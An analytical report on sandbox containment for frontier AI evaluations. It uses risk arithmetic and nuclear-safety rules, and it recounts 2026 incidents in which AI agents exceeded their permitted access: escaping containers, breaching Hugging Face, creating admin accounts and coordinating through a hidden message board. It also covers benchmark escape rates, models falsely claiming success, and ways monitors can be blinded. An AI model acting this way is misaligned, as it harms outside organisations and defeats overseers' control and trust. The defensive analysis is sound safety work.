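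AISI's tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks, show how quickly that possibility can become real. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended range. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had compromised the range without help in every completed run. The network was hardened and had no planted way in, and both models did original security research to break it. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the July incidents at OpenAI and AISI, had never compromised this range.

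GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, about a sixtieth of the $10,000 in the example from Abdelnabi and colleagues. However, the range had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result also comes from a company network rather than a sandbox, so it does not give a failure rate for a container or a hypervisor. It does show that within eight months models went from beating a weak network to beating a hardened one, which required getting past a series of different obstacles.

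Giving an existing model more computing power can have a similar effect. Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite AISI research in which agents completed more steps of a simulated attack as they used more computing power, with no sign of levelling off. The best run completed 22 of 32 steps. An evaluator who gives an agent more computing power therefore increases the strain on several layers without changing the model or the sandbox.

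The same general skills work against many kinds of software. In July, OpenAI's agents exploited flaws in containers, the package service and a host's kernel, which all serve different purposes.

Virtual machines appear to have held at both OpenAI and AISI that month. Hypervisors may be much harder to defeat than the other layers, or agents may have had easier routes available.

If stronger models make more similar mistakes, as Goel and colleagues' results suggest, replacing two old monitors with two better ones could reduce the number of events that each misses but increase the share that both miss.

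Some layers depend much less on the agent's skill. If a computer has no physical connection to an outside network, a more capable agent is no better able to escape over that network. A technician could still plug in the wrong cable, but a more capable agent does not make that mistake more likely unless it can influence the technician.

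## Deciding how many layers are enough

After listing a sandbox's layers and looking for what they share, an assessor needs a target and a rule for which layers count towards it to decide whether the sandbox is good enough. The target is the highest chance of the top event that the evaluator will accept. Counting the layers is not enough, because three layers that depend on one password may protect less than two that share nothing.

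### A target for each campaign

The most useful unit for setting a target is the evaluation campaign, meaning all the runs an evaluator carries out for one purpose, such as testing a model before release. A target for each run can look strict and still allow a lot of harm across a campaign. Irregular gives a ceiling of one run in 10,000 for incidents in its advanced simulations. At exactly that rate, a campaign of 5,000 independent runs would have a 39% chance of at least one incident.

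An evaluator can set a limit based on how often it would tolerate an incident. For example, if it runs 50 campaigns a year and would accept one action outside the test every 20 years, the limit is one in 1,000 campaigns, or 0.001. Actions outside the test can range from sending a stray message through a web form to taking over a company's servers, so the evaluator would probably want a lower limit for the more serious ones.

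A good reason to publish the risk target is that the people who bear the risk are often not the people who set the target. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, points out that an evaluation can harm organisations that do not train, evaluate or host the model. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how much risk OpenAI's tests could pose to it.

No laboratory, institute or regulator was known to have set such a target by early December 2026. Other industries have them. Airliner designers must show that any catastrophic failure condition is expected at most about once in a billion flight hours. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that British nuclear safety also uses numerical targets, whereas AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before extra precautions apply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*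 (2025) finds no explicit risk tolerance in one company's framework and recommends that the company state the maximum risk it will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity.

Official guidance since the incidents has focused on which controls to have. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), NIST, NSA and CISA, three US agencies responsible for technical standards and cybersecurity, recommend ten practices and advise evaluators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes for model tests, but compliance is voluntary. The Australian Signals Directorate followed in November with *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), which warns against relying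 solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

A numerical target can rule a sandbox out if the estimated risk from known causes alone exceeds the limit, although nobody can show that a sandbox meets the target, because the beta factor for sandboxes is unknown. A target also gives the evaluator an estimate to recalculate for each new model. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. With a written limit, somebody would have had to check whether the old estimate still held.

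### Two rules from nuclear safety

Nuclear regulators also use rules that do not require estimating a probability. The best known is the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to still do its job after any single failure. American reactor regulations treat all failures that result from one occurrence as a single failure, however many components are disabled.

In a fault tree, this means that no minimal cut set may have only one member. The earlier example fails once the analyst adds S, the false belief that the environment is sealed, because S alone is enough to cause the top event. Irregular's test environments would also have failed, since one misunderstanding left the network open and nobody was monitoring the runs live. AISI's July tests would have failed too, because they relied on monitoring alone to stop an agent from misusing the internet.

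The criterion is easy to apply but crude. It rules out a sandbox with a single fatal fault that occurs once in a million campaigns but allows one with two independent faults that each occur once in ten campaigns, although the second sandbox is 10,000 times as likely to fail. Engineers have also mostly applied it to the failure of individual components and needed separate analysis to find common causes. An assessor who applied it only to a sandbox's individual components would check each firewall and monitor but overlook the false belief.

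German reactor rules go further and require designers to assume that the single failure happens while another part of the system is out of service for maintenance. For a sandbox, this could justify a third layer, because when the monitor is offline for an update, the remaining layers must still contain the agent if one of them fails. An evaluator could instead stop all runs during updates, which would take less work than building another layer.

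The second rule is about what the layers are for. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by a group of experts who advise the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes five levels of protection, each of which should limit the damage if the one before it fails. The right-hand column of the table suggests rough equivalents for a sandbox.

| Level | Purpose in a reactor | Rough equivalent in a sandbox |
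|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Solvable tasks, clear limits, correct settings |
| 2 | Detect failures and control abnormal operation | Monitoring that pauses a run when an agent starts probing its surroundings |
| 3 | Control accidents that the design anticipated | Virtual machine and network boundary that withstand an attempt to get out |
| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit their effects | Outer boundary, revoked credentials, shutdown of the whole cluster |
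| 5 | Reduce the harm from a release | Warning affected organisations and removing what agents left behind |

Someone counting layers could easily put five barriers at level 3 and none at level 5. In July, OpenAI could not warn Hugging Face because it recognised its agents' part in the intrusion only after the attack was over. The American guidance covers the later levels better than most descriptions of sandboxes. Its ten practices include shutting down unwanted activity, strengthening containment before agents resume work, and coordinating with affected parties.

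### Which barriers count

Chemical plants use a method called layer of protection analysis. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, described it in *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001). The analyst takes one scenario at a time, estimates how often its initiating event occurs, and multiplies that frequency by the chance that each protective layer fails. If the result exceeds the tolerable frequency, the plant needs another layer or a better one.

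Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is safe only if the layers are independent, so the method has strict tests for which barriers an analyst may count. A barrier must be effective, meaning it can stop this particular scenario in time; independent of the initiating event and of every other barrier counted; and auditable, meaning somebody can confirm that it works. An alarm and the operator who responds to it count as one barrier.

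Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent makes an allowed service relay its traffic in one campaign out of 50. The inventory lists a virtual machine and a network boundary, which each fail once in 100 campaigns, and monitoring with a response team, which fails once in ten. Multiplying these four rates gives 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one in five million.

The virtual machine and the network boundary both fail the first test because neither stops traffic that an allowed service relays. That leaves monitoring as the only layer in this scenario, provided it covers the service and staff can stop a run in time. The risk is then 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, which is 10,000 times the first answer and twice the limit of 0.001. Strictly limiting what the service itself may contact would add a second layer.

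| Possible layer | Effective? | Independent? | Auditable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement in the prompt that there is no internet | Not if the network is open | No, it depends on the same belief as the network settings | Yes |
| Explicit ban on outside access | Partly | Of the network settings, yes | Partly, by replaying runs |
| Monitor that nobody watches live | No, the alarm comes too late | Possibly | Yes |
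| Virtual machine, against an agent breaking out of a container | Yes | Of the container's kernel, yes | Yes |

A layer's independence from the initiating event is harder to establish in a sandbox than in a chemical plant, because an agent, unlike rising pressure in a tank, can search for weak points. A strict analyst would therefore give no technical layer full credit for it. Even layers that pass all three tests may share an undiscovered cause of failure, and the method doesn't account for this when it multiplies their failure probabilities.

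### What a third layer adds

The beta-factor model from the earlier section on estimates allows for unknown shared causes. The next table assumes that Q, the chance that a layer fails at some point in a campaign, is 0.01 and that every layer is exposed to the same shared cause. All the figures are illustrative.

| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, β = 5% | All fail, β = 2.5% |
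|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 5.9 in 10,000 | 3.5 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.0 in 10,000 | 2.5 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 5.0 in 10,000 | 2.5 in 10,000 |

With β at 5%, the second layer cuts the risk by a factor of about 17. The third cuts the remaining risk by 15%, and the fourth by less than 0.2%. Halving β instead of adding a third layer would cut the risk by about 42%.

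In this model, adding layers cannot reduce the probability that all of them fail below βQ, which is 0.0005 in the middle column. If the limit is 0.001, two layers are enough and one is not. If the limit is 0.0004, no number of such layers is enough at β = 5%, but two layers with β = 2.5% would be. An assessor should therefore compare the limit with βQ before deciding how many layers to build.

A third layer helps more when each layer is weaker. If each layer fails in one campaign out of ten and β is still 5%, two layers fail together in about 1.4% of campaigns and three in about 0.6%. Halving β with two layers would only lower the rate to 1.2%, so adding a third layer is better. As a rough guide, extra layers are worth having while coincidence causes a large share of the joint failures, but they add almost no protection once shared causes dominate.

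The table also assumes that a new layer shares the old layers' weakness. If a third layer were immune to the shared cause and failed in one campaign out of 100, it would cut the 5.9 in 10,000 by a factor of 100. If the shared cause were a stolen administrator password, a physically unplugged network cable might be such a layer, but another firewall that accepts the same password would not.

Nobody can measure β for a sandbox, so an evaluator cannot confirm that a change has halved it. But the evaluator can find and remove specific causes, such as a shared credential or one file that controls two layers. Removing a cause reduces the risk by roughly the probability of that cause, even if the remaining β is unknown.

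### When another layer makes things worse

The arithmetic so far assumes that an extra layer never does harm. The political scientist Scott Sagan challenged that assumption in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), where he described three ways in which adding guards might make nuclear facilities less secure.

Adding a safeguard makes a system more complex, and the new safeguard can fail in new ways or cause other parts to fail. In 1966, metal plates fitted as a safety feature in the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Similarly, each guard added to a security force raises the chance that at least one of them is working for an adversary.

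Similarly, OpenAI's package service was partly a safeguard but became the agents' main route out. Even a small side effect can outweigh the benefit of a third layer. In the table, the third layer lowers the risk by 0.9 in 10,000, so if that layer's software opened a new way out in one campaign out of 10,000, the sandbox would be slightly less safe than with two layers.

An AI supervisor is in some ways like an extra guard. Lu warns that agents that help run an evaluation may also behave unsafely, and says that neither they nor the agents under test should be able to change the safety controls.

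Sagan's second mechanism is neglected duty, in which people may watch less carefully because they know somebody else is also watching. If one team misses 10% of dangerous events, adding an equally good team whose mistakes are independent of the first's would reduce the share missed by both to 1%. But if each team relaxed and missed 30%, they would together miss 9%, even if their mistakes were still independent. If each missed more than about 32%, the two teams would do worse than the first team working alone.

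The third is riskier use, since people who feel better protected may take more risks. An evaluator who adds a layer might give agents longer runs or more network access, or switch off more safeguards. If the new layer halves the risk of each run but the evaluator then does three times as many runs, the total risk goes up.

Research on organisations with very good safety records supports the opposite view. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) studied flight operations on American aircraft carriers, where several people watch the same landing and any of them may stop it. They concluded that this redundancy helped crews work safely in dangerous conditions. Overlapping duties evidently need not lead to neglect. But carrier crews train together constantly and see the results of their mistakes at once, and staff who review alarms from thousands of automated runs do neither.

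Sagan's argument is therefore stronger at some points in the table than at others. Adding a second layer reduces the illustrative risk so much that only very large side effects could cancel the benefit. A fourth layer reduces it so little that almost any side effect would make adding it a mistake. The type of layer also matters. Unplugging a cable, for example, adds no code and creates no duty that someone could neglect, although an evaluator might still run riskier tests because of it.

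### Designs announced since the incidents

OpenAI's August report describes a new architecture for research sandboxes, in which high-risk or untrusted model code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines (microVMs, according to The Stack). Two layers of network isolation surround this code, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster's infrastructure. OpenAI also says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can reach.

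OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) comes close to a single-failure criterion. It says the network controls are designed so that one compromised workload or supporting service does not, by itself, allow unauthorised access to the internet or other internal networks. The stated rule does not cover an administrator's mistake or a false belief among staff, the kind of cause that opened Irregular's network.

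OpenAI calls the cluster's network controls independent of those at the sandbox. Its description partly supports this, since the two operate in different places and further controls should prevent a compromised workload from changing its own boundary. But OpenAI does not say whether the two layers share a team, a set of rules or an administrator's password. If both allow the same service, a flaw in that service could defeat both, as happened in July. High-risk workloads may still use a cached internet service for specific workflows, so an assessor would want to examine that service first.

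Since the incidents, Anthropic has moved its high-risk cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation and added a classifier that monitors runs live, though it does not call these new layers independent. If a model tries aggressively to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier should block the action, end the task and alert a human. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to monitor runs continuously, state explicit limits in every prompt, and use a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model.

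| Announced change | Independence that the description supports | Possible shared cause to ask about |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: virtual-machine sandboxes | Separate kernel for each sandbox | Physical machine, hypervisor, updates |
| OpenAI: two layers of network isolation | Enforcement in two different places | Rules, administrators, services that both allow |
| Anthropic: live classifier | Can act even if the network is open by mistake | Blind spots in common with the model it watches |
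| Anthropic: limits phrased as instructions | Apply whether the network is open or closed | The model's willingness to obey |
| Anthropic: practices for outside evaluators | Several barriers at each evaluator | A mistake in the common guidance |

By the strict tests, Anthropic has gone from one enforced layer to two, the sandbox and the classifier. Anthropic also wants evaluators to verify the configuration before every evaluation. This check does not add a layer, but it should make the layer it checks fail less often.

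Both companies mainly describe what they have built or are building, not how often it fails. Anthropic does report one search of its recent internal evaluations, which found no case of a model breaking the boundary of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. The search did find misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Other layers may have held when one was faulty. An assessor cannot calculate a failure rate from these findings without knowing how often models tried to go further.

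OpenAI's changes have interrupted its work and increased its use of computing power. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August it still had a significant number of workloads on hold. It estimates that its expanded monitoring of models' reasoning and actions adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work uses. Smaller evaluators may be unable to afford this, and Lu suggests that they share infrastructure and reuse evidence about how well its controls work. Sharing would lower the cost, but it carries the same risk of a common fault as AISI's toolkit.

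### Isolation and realism

The simplest way to keep an agent off the internet is to have no connection. Security experts interviewed in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) said that air-gapped environments, which have no link to outside networks, may now be essential because OpenAI's agents had got past the ordinary network restrictions.

Irregular disagrees in part, arguing that controlled internet access is sometimes critical because real attackers use the internet and a scenario without it is less realistic. AISI gave its agents access for a similar reason, and to let them download tools. If an offline test makes a model look weaker than it is, the developer may release it with too few safeguards. People could then misuse the released model and do much more harm than one escaped agent would.

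This argument is strongest for tests of internet use, such as whether a model can research a company from public sources. It is weaker when an agent only needs software or reference material, which an evaluator can load before the run. Neither Irregular's account nor AISI's includes how much lower models score offline. An evaluator could find out by running the same tasks online and offline with an older model that is less able to do damage.

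Lu proposes a compromise called nested containment. The agent works in an inner sandbox whose controls the evaluator may relax, and a separately enforced outer boundary protects the real world. Simulated external systems sit between the two, so the evaluator can see what the agent does when it reaches beyond the inner sandbox. The run may continue after the agent crosses the inner boundary, but it must stop if the agent threatens the outer one, a preset limit is reached, or the evaluator loses adequate monitoring.

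In such a test, the inner sandbox should not count as a layer, because the evaluator expects the agent to get through it. With the illustrative figures, a single outer boundary would fail in one campaign out of 100, ten times the limit of 0.001, so the evaluator would need a second outer boundary. Sagan's point about riskier use also applies here, since the outer boundary makes evaluators willing to relax the inner one.

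A model that often encounters convincing simulations of the internet may be more likely to mistake the real internet for one, as Claude Mythos 5 did in the Irregular tests. The outer boundary therefore has to hold even if the model is not cautious.

Some tests will still need the live internet. AISI no longer grants access by default and now requires evaluators to justify it. Anthropic asks whether it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a run in which a model exceeds its declared scope. This matters because an open network leaves monitoring and response as the only enforced barrier. If every campaign contained a dangerous action, that barrier could miss one in no more than 1 of 1,000 campaigns to meet a limit of 0.001.

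Monitoring in the AISI and Irregular incidents fell far short of that standard. An evaluator could restrict access to a short list of read-only sites, which would limit the damage that monitoring has to prevent. If that restriction would defeat the purpose of the test, and the evaluator cannot show that monitoring is good enough, the evaluator should run the test offline and report the score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

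## Checking the layers before and during a run

The rules for counting layers apply to a sandbox's design. The sandbox an agent runs in may be configured differently, so an assessor needs to know how the evaluator checks it. In August 2026 Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of checks, and said it also follows them internally.

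### Before a run

By default, the sandbox should have no internet access, and the evaluator should verify this before every evaluation. Reading the settings is a weak check, because the person checking them may share the misunderstanding of the person who wrote them. Trying to connect to the internet from the finished environment is better, because the result doesn't depend on anyone's understanding of the settings. The test should cover every machine in the exercise. In two of Anthropic's four incidents, the model went online through machines it was supposed to attack, so a test from the agent's own container could have missed the problem.

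This check targets event S in the earlier fault tree, the false belief that the environment is sealed. Suppose the check finds 95% of open networks, whether they result from that belief or from a simple mistake. With the tree's other invented numbers, the chance that an agent acts outside the test falls from 0.0035 to 0.00065 per evaluation. Making the monitor ten times as good instead would reduce it only to 0.00215. Most of the risk that remains after the check comes from allowed services that relay traffic. A simple connection test can miss these, so the evaluator also has to test what each allowed service can fetch or forward.

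The sandbox's only outside connection should be to the model, and the keys for that connection should stay outside the environment, where the agent cannot take them. An evaluator can also search the environment for other credentials and list what each one gives access to. A credential that many runs share, or that opens several systems, could be a common cause of failure. *Securing AI testing environments* recommends short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly, which would limit the damage from any the search missed.

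Evaluators should also confirm that each task is solvable, because an impossible task can send many agents looking for a way out at the same time. SandboxEscapeBench, AISI's benchmark of container escapes, checked this by writing a working solution for every task and running the task with that solution supplied to the model. If the model still fails, the task or the test software is probably broken.

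Broken tasks are common enough to justify this work. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month from April, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems including broken tasks, misconfigurations and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Agents can also get stuck on a solvable task, either because it is too hard for them or because the target goes offline during the run, as one did at Irregular.

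Every prompt should define the permitted targets, actions and networks. Anthropic wants evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because an instruction still applies if the network is open. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, tested how much such measures help. They gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where something outside the sandbox would help them finish. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases.

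Simple measures, including describing the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a tool to report weaknesses, reduced the rate at which agents reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. If the largest reduction applied to a rate of one in three, agents would still do so in about one case in 75. The scenarios were designed to be tempting, so the rate in ordinary evaluations may be much lower, but a campaign can include thousands of runs. Instructions are worth having, but an assessor should not count them as an enforced layer.

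Finally, the evaluator should let the model under test examine the sandbox. The model first analyses the configuration, then tries to escape, and is told to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic specifies close human supervision and no internet access, and recommends a second sandbox around the first. It also advises testing for a long time, because an evaluation may give agents thousands of chances to find a weakness.

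This exercise can reveal whether a more capable model has weakened several layers at once, because the attacker in the test is the model that the layers will have to contain. But it can miss weaknesses that the model does not notice. According to CyberScoop, the American guidance therefore recommends that humans as well as AI systems attack the controls, and that AI systems be used only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems.

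### SandboxEscapeBench: a test of one layer

AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* presents SandboxEscapeBench as the first systematic test of whether agents can break out of containers. Each container runs inside a virtual machine, and an agent succeeds if it retrieves text from a file outside the container but inside the virtual machine. An agent that escapes the container is therefore still inside the outer sandbox.

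The benchmark has 18 tasks, and each contains a known type of weakness. Four involve the software that manages groups of containers, eight involve the software that runs individual containers or its settings, and six involve the kernel. Security experts rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5, based on how long a specialist would need. Tasks at the two easiest levels should take less than half an hour, and the hardest tasks should take one to two hours.

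In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, each model attempted each task five times. The first models could use up to 2.5 million tokens (short units of text that a model reads or writes) per attempt, and models released later could use up to 100 million.

| Model | Token limit per attempt | Attempts that escaped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
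| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | About 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | About 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | About 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | About 84% |

The last four percentages follow from the reported numbers of failures, assuming 90 attempts per model. The paper also gives 56% for Opus 4.5, which may be the share of tasks the model solved at least once (10 of 18).

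GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 succeeded in 40% of attempts at level 3 and in none at levels 4 and 5. Less than five months after the release of Opus 4.5, Mythos Preview solved every task at least once. Some of the improvement came from a higher token limit, since success rose steadily with the number of tokens in the original tests. Stronger models have appeared since, including the GPT-6 Astra models that beat AISI's hardest simulated network, but the public benchmark can no longer measure how much better they are at escaping. AISI also keeps a private set of tasks.

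The researchers deliberately put a weakness in every container, so these rates don't show how often an evaluator's own containers would fail. In a fault tree, an assessor could split "the container fails" into two events under an AND-gate: the container has a known weakness, and the agent finds and uses it. For the strongest models, the assessor should now set the probability of the second event close to 1. The chance of failure then depends mostly on the first event, which the evaluator can make less likely by configuring containers carefully and installing updates promptly.

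The paper recommends treating ordinary Docker isolation as insufficient by default. It cites advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to use at least a hypervisor, with further container isolation inside it. The benchmark excludes attacks on the hypervisor, so it doesn't measure how often that outer layer fails.

While developing the tasks, the researchers found four unintended ways out. Two relied on default login details in the virtual machine, which let the model bypass the container's defences altogether. Although the researchers had designed the environment specifically to contain escapes, they still needed several rounds of testing to find and close these routes.

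The results also show how an evaluator could misread an escape attempt. GPT-5.2 stopped trying before it reached its token limit in 92% of its failed attempts, so many of those failures are weak evidence that the container was secure. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly claimed success in 87% of the failures that the researchers examined. An evaluator should judge success by an objective sign, such as the hidden text, and check how hard the model tried.

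All 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts crashed the sandbox, as did between 47% and 65% of the failed attempts by each of the three other later models. Sometimes the whole virtual machine stopped responding. The paper counts a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and stop the agent from acting. But a crash could also disable a monitor running in the same virtual machine, so the evaluator needs an alarm outside that machine that goes off when the monitor's signal stops.

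### During a run

Anthropic asks evaluators to continuously monitor each model's reasoning, actions and network activity. The monitor can be another model or a set of fixed rules, but it must have a description of what the exercise permits. If a run exceeds those limits, the monitor should alert a human and end it.

An evaluator who adds a monitor should also find out what it shares with the system it watches.

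| What they may share | How the shared element could defeat both | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as a machine or a credential | Losing the machine or the credential disables the sandbox and the alarm together | Stop the monitor on purpose and see whether anyone receives an alert |
| Evidence, such as the transcript or the model's reasoning | A false record misleads the monitor | Compare the transcript with network logs from outside the sandbox |
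| Assumptions, such as the description of the exercise | The agent and the monitor both accept a real target as fictional | Ask someone who did not write the scenario to check its names and addresses |

In July, OpenAI's agents reached the credentials for its monitoring sensors, which were a possible link between layers through infrastructure. The description of the exercise is a less obvious link. The agent and the monitor both rely on it to know the exercise's limits, so one mistake in it could mislead both.

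OpenAI is adding automated tests of whether its controls still work, as well as tripwires, which are decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. A tripwire does not depend on the agent's explanation of its actions, so it complements a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning. In October 2026 METR reported that outside testers had found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI then widened the monitoring's coverage.

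That month, Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor and restrain models in testing environments, because there is too much data for people to read. The American guidance warns against relying on AI monitors alone. Since models' errors are correlated, a second AI monitor may add less protection than a network rule or a person reading a random sample of transcripts.

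Under its new response rules, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag a concern. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and the people paged can end the experiment. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

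The rule makes pausing the default when staff are unsure. It would have required OpenAI's responders to pause the evaluation they let continue on 27 June. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the system knowing what had happened, and a different kind of incident might be harder to recognise.

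Even if staff meet both limits, an hour can pass between the first detection and the pause. This compares well with the five and a half hours before OpenAI began stopping runs on 19 July, but it is too long for some kinds of harm. The malicious package from the Irregular tests reached 15 systems in less than an hour. Anthropic's live classifier suits such cases better because it can block an action before it takes effect. OpenAI's slower process gives people time to judge activity that looks suspicious only as a whole.

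False alarms could undermine either approach. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 5% of 5,000 runs. Staff would have to examine 250 false alarms, which would take 125 hours at half an hour each. They might also become too quick to dismiss real alarms. Anthropic found in its review of training environments that people sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false positives.

By 1 October AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring, and reassessed the design of its evaluations and their environments. Its August plan called for monitoring that could flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen, and for checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. AISI calls the work so far the first phase.

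Evaluators also need to test whether they can stop a run, as the Australian guidance advises. Shutting down everything at once can be hard. By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported that all workloads using the family of internal models behind most of the attack were shut down. They later found another version from the same family and stopped it on 29 July, ten days after the alarm. OpenAI is now building tools to halt evaluations across the company by workload, type of agent or task. Such a tool still needs a complete list of what is running, and it should not depend on a service that the agents could disable.

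Under the American guidance, senior executives should be more directly involved in decisions to pause or restart work, after staff brief them on the risks. This could have helped OpenAI in early July, when the leaders handling the response did not know about the agents' message board. But an omission can mislead every executive who relies on the same summary of an incident, so it would help to have someone outside the evaluation team check what they receive.

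### After a run

A run can leave behind accounts, files and messages that affect later runs. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages, and shut down six groups of containers that models had started. Under the American guidance, testers should search for such leftovers and for unauthorised communication. If they miss something, the next run's agent may start with access it did not have to obtain, even if every setting is correct.

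Audits of old records can also show that a problem began earlier than anyone thought. OpenAI's detailed account starts with an agent that left a file on the package service on 8 May, but its timeline includes a file that agents wrote there on 20 April. Audits can also reveal causes in a model's training for its later behaviour in evaluations. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning and actions in millions of past runs and found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their environment.

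AISI is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour. It has also released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. CyberScoop reports that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar sandbox escapes may have occurred over the summer. This estimate is speculative, and Anthropic's very large search found only four serious incidents. But companies have searched their records to different extents, and transcript searches can miss activity recorded only in other systems' logs.

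Evaluators should also record near misses. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An open network that no agent used would not meet this definition, even though a layer had failed. Evaluators who recorded only control incidents would therefore miss many of the single-layer failures they need for estimating how often layers fail together.

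Evaluators should repeat the checks whenever the sandbox or model changes, or the model gets a larger budget. OpenAI notes that several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a security gap. Reviewing each change separately could miss such a gap, but testing the whole environment might reveal it. OpenAI plans to have its own models test the research environment regularly. This would make frequent testing practical, but these models may miss the same weaknesses as related models that monitor the runs.

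Checking that the old flaws are fixed is not enough after a repair. After OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July, agents soon used a different flaw.

### Towards a shared standard

No binding technical standard for these sandboxes appears to exist as of early December 2026. The closest thing to a shared standard is the American guidance, which covers preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. It builds on NIST's cybersecurity framework, so companies can add its recommendations to procedures they already use. Anthropic's practices are more specific about what to do before a run, but they cover only Anthropic and the partners that test its models. Anthropic plans to refine them with those partners and extend them beyond evaluations.

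*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October, sets out the technical practices AISI considers most urgent and how it will work with industry to develop them. Irregular has announced a white paper on conducting cyber evaluations securely, but does not appear to have published it yet. Irregular's experience could be especially useful because the company has tested models for several developers and has seen one fault affect all of them.

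A standard would make it easier for an assessor to compare sandboxes, and for a developer and an outside evaluator to agree on who checks the network. It could also spread a mistake if everyone used the same test and it missed a route out of the sandbox. Evaluators could reduce that risk by agreeing on what a check must establish, such as that no machine in the exercise can reach the internet, but using different tools to check it.

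The American guidance also encourages companies to work with independent external auditors. Critics quoted by CyberScoop think Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why they do not use more established security firms. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike, though, to validate key findings about its July incident. A security firm may know more about networks and a research organisation more about how models behave, so an evaluator that used both would be less likely to have its sandbox and its audit fail because of the same blind spot.
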